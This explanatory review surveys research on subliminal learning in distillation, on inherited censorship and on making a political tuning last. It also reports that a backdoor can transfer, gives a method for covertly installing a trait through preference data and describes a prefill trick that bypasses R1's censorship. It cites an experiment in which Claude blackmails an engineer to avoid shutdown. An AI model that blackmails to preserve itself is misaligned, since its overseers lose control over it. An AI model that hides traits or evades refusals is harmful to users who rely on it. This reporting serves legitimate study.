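Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher to love an animal, such as owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without showing it the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's, and does so more often than a control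 student whose teacher had no such prompt.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires a teacher and student built from the same base model, according to Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

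ηJᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Wherever the two models' outputs differ, training therefore moves the student partly in the direction of the teacher's tuning, even if the prompt is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher for many other reasons, and the change Δ might have a completely different effect on it.

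The calculation assumes that someone changed the teacher's weights. A system prompt doesn't change them, but Feng and colleagues describe one explanation in which the prompt acts like a steering vector that training then builds into the student.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also replaced the animals with politicians. They trained each Qwen2.5-7B student on 10,000 lists of numbers. The control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher had been prompted to love Trump named him in about 78%. On average, preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals.

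Students trained on the lists from the politician-loving teachers also refused questions about politicians less often than the original Qwen model and the control student, which refused 20% to 25% of them. Training on data with no political content could therefore weaken a model's tendency to avoid political questions, although naming a favourite politician is very different from having consistent positions on taxes or immigration.

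Inspecting the data might not reveal the problem. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 3 4B was less susceptible to the effect, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost none of it. The effect was also weaker when the teachers continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers.

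### How much of a trait transfers

The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked with LoRA adapters of medium width and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues corrected part of this result by choosing the best learning rate for each width, and found that transfer was strongest in the narrowest adapters. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a LoRA adapter of width 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

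Full fine-tuning could also transfer the teacher's preference for cats, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a narrow adapter. This is surprising, because a narrow adapter has less freedom to change the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that the restriction favours simple solutions, and a general fondness for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than learning their many small irregularities. Adding distinct examples increased transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

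An inherited trait may appear only in certain settings. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model tuned to favour wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A company that tests a student under one system prompt and sells it under another could therefore miss an inherited political leaning.

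The choice of questions can also hide a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday requests. This is a reason to look for inherited politics in stories and advice as well as in questionnaire answers.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured transfer with a method that closely matches controlled retention. They steered two teachers to stop refusing harmful requests, then collected the teachers' answers to harmless ones. Each student started as the same model as its teacher and trained only on those answers. To get the transfer ratio, they divided the difference in compliance between the steered teacher's student and the ordinary teacher's student by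 the difference between those two teachers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Strength of steering | Teacher complied | Student complied | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
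| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama's students inherited almost nothing until the teacher's safety training had nearly collapsed, but Qwen's inherited a substantial part even under milder steering. The strongest steering also garbled 19% of the Llama teacher's answers, which makes that result less reliable. If political leans behaved similarly, a student might keep little of a mild lean and much more of an extreme one. However, Konig and colleagues tested safety refusals, and a political lean might not have a similar threshold.

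Subliminal learning also works with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the original text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the teacher's preference. By analogy, a right-leaning teacher could pass on its lean while faithfully rewording left-wing articles, though nobody seems to have tested this. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviours, including a backdoor, can also transfer, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

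### When teacher and student are different models

Companies often distil one developer's model into another's, which makes subliminal learning less likely. Feng and colleagues found that preferences could pass between different base models through training data made up of numbers, but only weakly.

The risk seems greater when the training data cover many subjects. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher is told to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary requests. A filter removes every answer that mentions the loved thing or seems to hint at it. A student trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if it is built on a different model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links such transfer to the breadth of the requests. But follow-up work found traces of the preference that human readers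 and language models could often identify in the answers. The student may be copying hints that the filter missed, rather than showing the effect that lists of numbers produce.

CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested a narrower and more commercial case in July 2026, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The teacher either refused politically sensitive questions about China or gave answers that favoured the Chinese government, and CTGT wanted to know whether the student would do the same.

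*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, by cgorlla, describes 152 matched pairs of prompts that the company wrote to separate censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (r = 0.948).

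On the core political questions, the teacher's answers about China differed from its answers to the matched prompts by 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from chance. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from. In one example that Semafor reports, the teacher claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

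The result is reassuring for a company that wants to distil a narrow skill from a Chinese model into an American one, but several features of the experiment made transfer unlikely. The two models had different starting weights, and the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The dataset was also small. CTGT's write-up, as quoted in the discussion of cgorlla's post, lists 176 examples for one kind of training and 181 for another, while subliminal-learning experiments typically use 10,000 or more.

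Some readers objected that financial problems were unlikely to teach political censorship. cgorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result but thought the debate needed data from a realistic business task. CTGT released its prompts and code, so others can repeat the test. However, this is a single company's study of one teacher, one family of students and one task, and it does not establish why the censorship did not transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest in distillation, although Semafor reports that the models it sells do not use Chinese models.

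CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen, where it considers transfer more likely. Its experiment also doesn't cover products built directly on a Chinese model's weights, which start with whatever political tuning those weights contain. The software company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 in this way.

### Conflicting results for a distilled Llama

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. The largest, usually called DeepSeek-R1-70B, started as Meta's Llama 3.3. Researchers disagree about how much of R1's censorship it inherited.

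Rager and colleagues used the method that exposed the refusals in the 8-bit version of R1-1776 to search for topics that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused to discuss. These included Taiwan, human rights, protests and COVID-19, all of which the original Llama discussed. The refusals therefore seem to have come from DeepSeek's training. The search cannot show whether DeepSeek included them deliberately or the student generalized from other examples.

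The model often left its reasoning section empty, which Rager and colleagues call thought suppression. This happened in 96% of the refusals in their sample, but also in short harmless answers and in longer ones that followed the Chinese government's position. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) independently found thought suppression in models distilled from R1.

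Naseh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same 70B model. They collected English prompts that R1 censored, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, and removed every prompt that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful, which left 10,030. DeepSeek-R1-70B censored 0.15% of these, or about 15 prompts, and the other five distilled models censored 0.25% to 0.30%.

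Casademunt and colleagues also considered this model for their work on suppressed facts but dropped it because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because DeepSeek had distilled R1 into an uncensored Llama. This is compatible with Rager and colleagues' result, since a model that refuses a question doesn't make a false statement about it.

Rager and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, because both counted refusals. Rager and colleagues searched for refused topics, so they found which refusals exist but did not measure how common they are in ordinary use. Yet a model that refuses at least half of requests about Taiwan should have refused many of the 10,030 prompts, which often concerned Taiwan.

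Different prompt formats could explain why the two teams' results differ. In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues began R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, and obtained full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored. If only one team's software started the distilled model's reasoning, the two teams could have seen very different refusal rates. Running both sets of questions on the same copy of the model, with the same format and numerical precision, would test this.

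Differences in training data may explain why Rager and colleagues found refusals while CTGT, whose data contained no censored answers, found no transfer. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some censored answers, partly because most of the few refusals they saw concerned Tiananmen Square. Their Taiwan experiment suggests that a student can learn censorship from a small number of such answers.

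A student can appear more censored than its teacher if researchers measure the two differently. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the full R1, accessed through DeepSeek's service, returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. Earlier researchers had found much higher rates in R1's distilled Qwen models. The study attributes the difference to the versions tested, but it also found subtler censorship in R1 that a count of errors and empty replies would miss, including mismatches between its reasoning and its final answers on political prompts.

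### Whether human raters pass on their opinions

In preference tuning, a model might similarly adopt the opinions of the people who rate its answers. Raters might favour answers that sound like they come from their own country or political side, even when the conversation is about cooking, and the model is trained on those choices.

In one experiment, researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the choices of raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 comparisons, all from conversations without a set political or moral topic. The researchers compared how the models and people in each country answered international opinion surveys.

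The copies did not reliably match their own raters' countries better than other countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American copy scored 0.022 higher on its own country than on the others, and the British copy scored 0.021 higher, while the Chilean and Mexican copies scored lower on their own countries. All four uncertainty intervals included zero. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, for example in how often they used colons and question marks.

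The experiment grouped raters by country rather than party, and opinions within a country vary widely, so it only indirectly tests whether political leans transfer. A larger model or dataset might also give a different result.

Preference data can carry a hidden trait if someone selects the comparisons for that purpose. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which gives each comparison the score

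w = [log p(preferred | trait) − log p(rejected | trait)] − [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)],

where "trait" means that a model has a system prompt describing the trait. A high score means that the prompt makes the preferred answer more attractive relative to the rejected one. Students trained on the highest-scoring comparisons can acquire the trait, even though the answers came from an existing dataset. A developer could in principle use this method to install a political lean with comparisons that look harmless one by one.

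### Distilling a neutral teacher

No published experiment seems to have distilled a politically neutral teacher and then checked whether its student was neutral too. The closest evidence comes from *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), which covers eight methods for stopping models from relying on misleading correlations in their training data. Ordinary distillation did not consistently preserve the reduction in this reliance, and many students relied on those correlations more than their teachers did. The reduction transferred best when teacher and student were similar in size.

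A student model probably has to be trained on balanced political answers to learn to give them. CTGT's result suggests that if a company distils only a neutral teacher's financial reasoning into another developer's left-leaning model, that model will keep its political lean, however carefully the teacher was trained to be neutral.

One remedy in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* is to start the student from the teacher's weights, which made the improvement more likely to transfer. But a shared starting point also makes subliminal learning more likely, so the same remedy could pass on an unwanted political lean.

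## What makes political tuning hold

Developers who want political tuning to last can introduce it earlier in training, spread it over more topics, teach the model the reasons behind its stances, protect the tuning while the model learns something else, or repeat it after every change. Researchers have tried a few of these methods on political stances, but most of the evidence comes from other traits, such as honesty, sarcasm and knowledge of music.

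### When the orientation enters the model

An orientation that a model acquires during pretraining might last longer, because the model encounters it in more contexts and later learning builds on it. To test how far pretraining text can shift a model's politics, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. Left-leaning Reddit posts had the largest effect, moving RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and neither more text nor more passes through it moved RoBERTa to the ends of the scale.

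The researchers then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same tens of thousands of labelled examples for each version. The version that had read left-leaning Reddit posts still did better than its right-leaning counterpart on hate speech against Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and worse on hate speech against white people (85.1 against 86.9). Some effect of the political text therefore seems to have survived training for another purpose. But the gaps are less than two points, and a classifier's mistakes are not political positions, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the political tuning remained.

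Assistants also pick up stances after pretraining. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, through fine-tuning and then preference tuning. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 92%.

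They fine-tuned each model on one of two general-purpose datasets, either WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca. Both datasets set the models' politics, although neither was designed to. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama-3-3B by 0.38, with most of that shift in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The models largely picked up the balance of views in their data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

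The researchers next applied three kinds of preference tuning, using the standard UltraFeedback dataset. PPO is a common reinforcement-learning method, and SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The table shows how the probability of each stance changed.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
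| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and conclude that fine-tuning sets a model's values while preference tuning rarely alters them. That seems too strong given this table, where neutrality declined in all nine rows, in one of them by almost a quarter of the scale.

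If the table describes the Llama-3-3B model trained on WildChat, as seems likely, the model kept roughly 55% to 74% of its acquired neutrality on immigration after preference tuning. This is one of the few cases in which researchers remeasured a model's acquired political disposition after a later, general-purpose round of training. It is not a proper durability test, though, because the neutrality was a by-product and there was no untuned copy for comparison. "Neutral" also covers evasive answers, which the chatbot behind WildChat often gave. The side that gained depended on the preference-tuning method, since on immigration DPO mostly turned neutral answers into opposition and SimPO turned them into support.

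The content of later training data matters as well as its place in the sequence. Preference tuning can move stances much further when the preferred and rejected answers disagree politically, which they rarely do in standard datasets. Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they trained Llama-3-3B to prefer the supportive answers, DPO raised its support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged.

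### Starting earlier still

Two models can score the same immediately after tuning and then forget at different rates. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models (135 million parameters) on data containing different amounts of text about music. They then trained each model on music text until it stopped improving, and finally on chemistry text. Before the chemistry training, the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, the models pretrained on more music text predicted it better.

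Early exposure helped even when every model saw the same total amount of music text, although models with less of that text left for the dedicated stage were worse at music to begin with. If political tuning works the same way, a test right after tuning can't show which version will last.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, studied something closer to values. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters and inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about 10% of the documents. One version was trained on the reflections from the start and another only near the end. After the usual assistant training, they trained each model on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models then followed the constitution less well, but those trained on the reflections from the start still followed it better than the others.

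A model that starts ahead can lose as much as another and still finish ahead, so keeping a lead does not mean it lost less. Refusals, however, got no clear protection from an early start. After the chemistry training, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. By analogy, a habit of declining political questions might wear off sooner than a habit of weighing both sides, but the experiment included no political test.

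Other research has found that beliefs planted through pretraining-style documents can survive later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they can also fade quickly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. The charter put egalitarian rules above profit. They then gave the model ordinary instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

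When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

Those 164 examples covered the same task as the test, so this is closer to replacing the earlier training than to weakening it with unrelated training. Still, it suggests that a large body of documents may not be enough to keep a model neutral. A few partisan examples could change how a model writes a briefing, even if it still describes itself as impartial and explains impartiality well.

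### Many topics or a few

Tuning that covers many political topics might last longer than narrow tuning because later training on one topic would disturb only part of it. But if the model's lean across those topics depends on the general political neurons described in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, later training on one political topic could shift its stance on all of them.

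The general neurons stood out on all six topics when the researchers compared left-leaning and right-leaning copies of a model. About 4.35% of all neurons were general, and about 0.65% were tied to a single topic. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right on all topics. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the matching topic.

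The researchers then developed InhibitFT, which freezes the general neurons during political fine-tuning to reduce how much a political lean trained on one topic spreads to others. The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's stances, scored from −1 to 1, typically moved on topics outside the training data after right-leaning training.

| Trained on | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
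|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

The reported reduction is 20.6% for Llama and about 20% on average across four models. The Llama figure matches the absolute fall in its average spread, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a relative fall of about a third. The reduction also varied widely by topic, from nearly half for crime to less than a tenth for science.

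InhibitFT narrows a political lean, but nobody has shown that this changes how long the lean lasts. The experiment also can't show how the neurons affect neutrality, because the prompts asked for a politically leaning answer and the grader could choose only left or right.

Training on a narrow set of examples can have broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and fairness only in conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks. But they tested whether the traits lasted only on a model trained across many domains, so the results don't show whether broader training makes the traits last longer.

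Training on some rules carries over only partly to others. The charter for the trading ships had seven rules, and in one experiment the final examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model whose training had not included the charter. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues also removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. A developer who demonstrates balance on taxes and guns but only describes it for abortion may get much less balance on abortion.

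Political tuning in one language also doesn't guarantee the same behavior in another, either at the start or after later training. GLM-Z1-9B discussed some Chinese political topics in English but refused to discuss them in Chinese. However, steering directions taken from English text shifted Llama's political answers in four other languages, which suggests that some of the underlying structure is shared.

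### A character instead of a role

A system prompt can give a model a role, but another prompt can instruct the model to drop it. Character training tries to make the desired traits part of the assistant's default behavior. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version of the method and used it to give three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malevolent ones.

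For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts in that character, and the researchers used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

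Researchers gave models personas through system prompts, steering or character training, then tested them with eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They used a separate classifier to check whether the persona was still recognizable in the reply. Personas from system prompts often disappeared. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training was the most reliable on average.

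In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the classifier recognized the persona in the continuation.

| Model | DPO only | DPO and self-written material |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

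The self-written material clearly helped the personas persist through a conversation that had started out of character. But none of the personas was political, and the method changed the manner of the answers more than their content. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined in their own style. A sarcastic tone is recognizable in almost any reply, whereas a view on taxes appears only when the subject comes up. Maiya and colleagues also did not train the models further afterwards.

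Training can suppress a persona as well as install one. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by having another model rewrite each prompt five times to try to bring the persona back. On the study's scale, suppression stayed at 100 for an impolite persona and 99 for an apathetic one, but fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for a flattering one. The flattering persona was among the hardest to keep suppressed, and a model that adapts to a user's politics behaves somewhat like it.

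The kind of training may also matter. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers were less sensitive to persona prompts than fine-tuned or distilled models. The same training made them worse at playing a persona on request. Political neutrality involves a similar trade-off, since a model should ignore a hint that the user is a socialist but still be able to write a socialist's speech.

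Jagadeesh and colleagues seem to have avoided much of this drawback. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits, then opened test conversations with different personas. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health tests.

| Opening prompt | Ordinary model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
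| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona that gives forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful personas did much less damage to the trained model than to the other model, while the helpful one improved both by about the same amount. Training can therefore make a model resist harmful prompts and still respond to helpful ones, at least where the developer can say which answers are harmful.

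### Whether reasons help

A model that has learned why to stay neutral might apply the principle to questions its training never covered. The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in invented dilemmas, where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

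Quality and explanation mattered more here than the amount of text. A dataset about a tenth the size, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked just as well. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution and found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. Unrelated or opposing training would be a harder test.

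In the charter experiments, Baines and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the rewards favoured neither. With supervised examples, reading the charter had increased a Gemma model's charter-following by 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

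The two results are compatible. Explanations can improve how a trait generalizes, while later rewards still determine whether the model acts on it. Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining reasons with demonstrations. For politics, a useful experiment would be to train one copy of a model on balanced answers and another on the same answers plus explanations of why balance matters, then give both the same customer-service training.

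### Protecting it while the model learns something else

Whoever does the later training can replay some of the earlier examples alongside the new ones. Minder and colleagues added 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples, which restored most of what the models had lost. The success rate of harmful requests fell back to about 2% for every version, including those without an early start. This small amount of replay did more for refusals than changing the whole of pretraining. A company could try the same with balanced political answers if the original developer shares them.

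Another option is to penalize movement away from the earlier model. PPO does this by maximizing

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the earlier model, p is the model in training and KL is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's answers. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. In *Value Drifts*, PPO changed Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by only 0.02 even when the training rewarded opposition to it. Larger values of β reduced the movement further, which supports the explanation that the penalty was responsible.

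This is direct political evidence, but the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, and Bhatia and colleagues used political ones. If a company trains on refund requests, the formula compares the two models' answers about refunds and does not directly limit changes in answers about immigration. To limit those changes directly, the company would have to add political prompts to the penalty.

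Freezing weights offers limited protection. LoRA freezes all of a model's original weights, yet PoliTune used it to give models strong political leanings. Freezing the general political neurons during customer-service training might work better, but those neurons would still receive signals from parts of the model that training can change. Selecting more neurons doesn't solve the problem either. In the InhibitFT experiments, the spread between topics grew again when the researchers widened the selection to 25%.

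All these protections need the cooperation of whoever trains the model next, but the original developer can prepare in case that person is less careful. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues found that replaying pretraining data during the tuning stage, or using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, helped a skill survive later training. Both added to the benefit of early exposure.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a more hostile case by fine-tuning their model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three general alignment tests fell by 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. On one of the health tests, its score fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other model, so the resistance was weakest in the area the new training targeted. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of the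 beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

The trained model also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. A political version of this training might need a check that it strengthens balanced answers and not just the tendency to refuse.

### Repeating the tuning

If nothing makes political tuning permanent, a company can treat it as maintenance. After retraining the model for its own purposes, the company tests the model's politics, repeats the political tuning if necessary and tests again. Political fine-tuning is cheap, so the company can often afford to repeat it. If the company also compresses the model by quantization, it has to run the final test afterward.

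Even harmless training can make test results harder to interpret. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models repeatedly rated the same statements while playing the same persona. After fine-tuning on harmless control data, the stability of their ratings fell by 60% on average. Most of the ratings that varied did so by a single point, which suggests noise around a steady answer. Someone who asked each question only once before and once after fine-tuning might mistake that noise for a shift in the model's answers.

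Developers who retune a model repeatedly may also be tempted to train it on the test. When Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios resembling those in its misconduct test, the test score improved, but separate measures of misconduct did not. The questions used for political retuning should therefore differ from those used to check it. Some of the checks should also be ordinary tasks, because the model that stopped following its charter would still have answered questions about the charter correctly.

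Maintenance doesn't make the tuning stronger. If the theory of elasticity applies to politics, extra rounds of tuning might make the first decline steeper. Maintenance also protects only the copies that receive it, and once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control whether other companies repeat the tuning.

### The objection that a lasting lean is hard to correct

Durability is a drawback when the tuning is wrong. A developer might discover that a model it tuned to be neutral presents a settled factual question as a matter of opinion, or an agency might find a partisan slant in a model it has already bought. Anything that protects the tuning from accidental changes could also make these mistakes harder to correct. The methods also work for harmful aims. Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure to give models a loving persona and one that sabotages its users.

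Neutrality and partisanship may not be equally durable. OpenAI's model rewarded for beneficial traits resisted harmful personas and was no less responsive to a helpful one, so a model might similarly resist pressure to take sides while remaining open to correction towards balance. But OpenAI's researchers had to define which traits to reward, and that would be harder for political balance, because people disagree much more about what counts as balance on abortion than about what counts as dangerous medical advice.

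Some political leans may already be more firmly fixed in existing models than others, for reasons unrelated to their merit. In *Value Drifts*, DPO strongly reinforced stances the model already favoured but only partly installed the opposite ones. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, and unrelated examples weakened a right lean in it more than a left one. A lean that matches a model's earlier training may therefore outlast both its opposite and a neutral disposition, whatever the developer intended.

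For now, the objection is strongest for customers who can only write prompts, because tuning that resists prompts would leave them with whatever political lean the model has. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can probably correct its politics, since 164 opposing examples were enough to overturn the effect of 190 million tokens in the charter experiment. A developer that kept the earlier weights can also start again.
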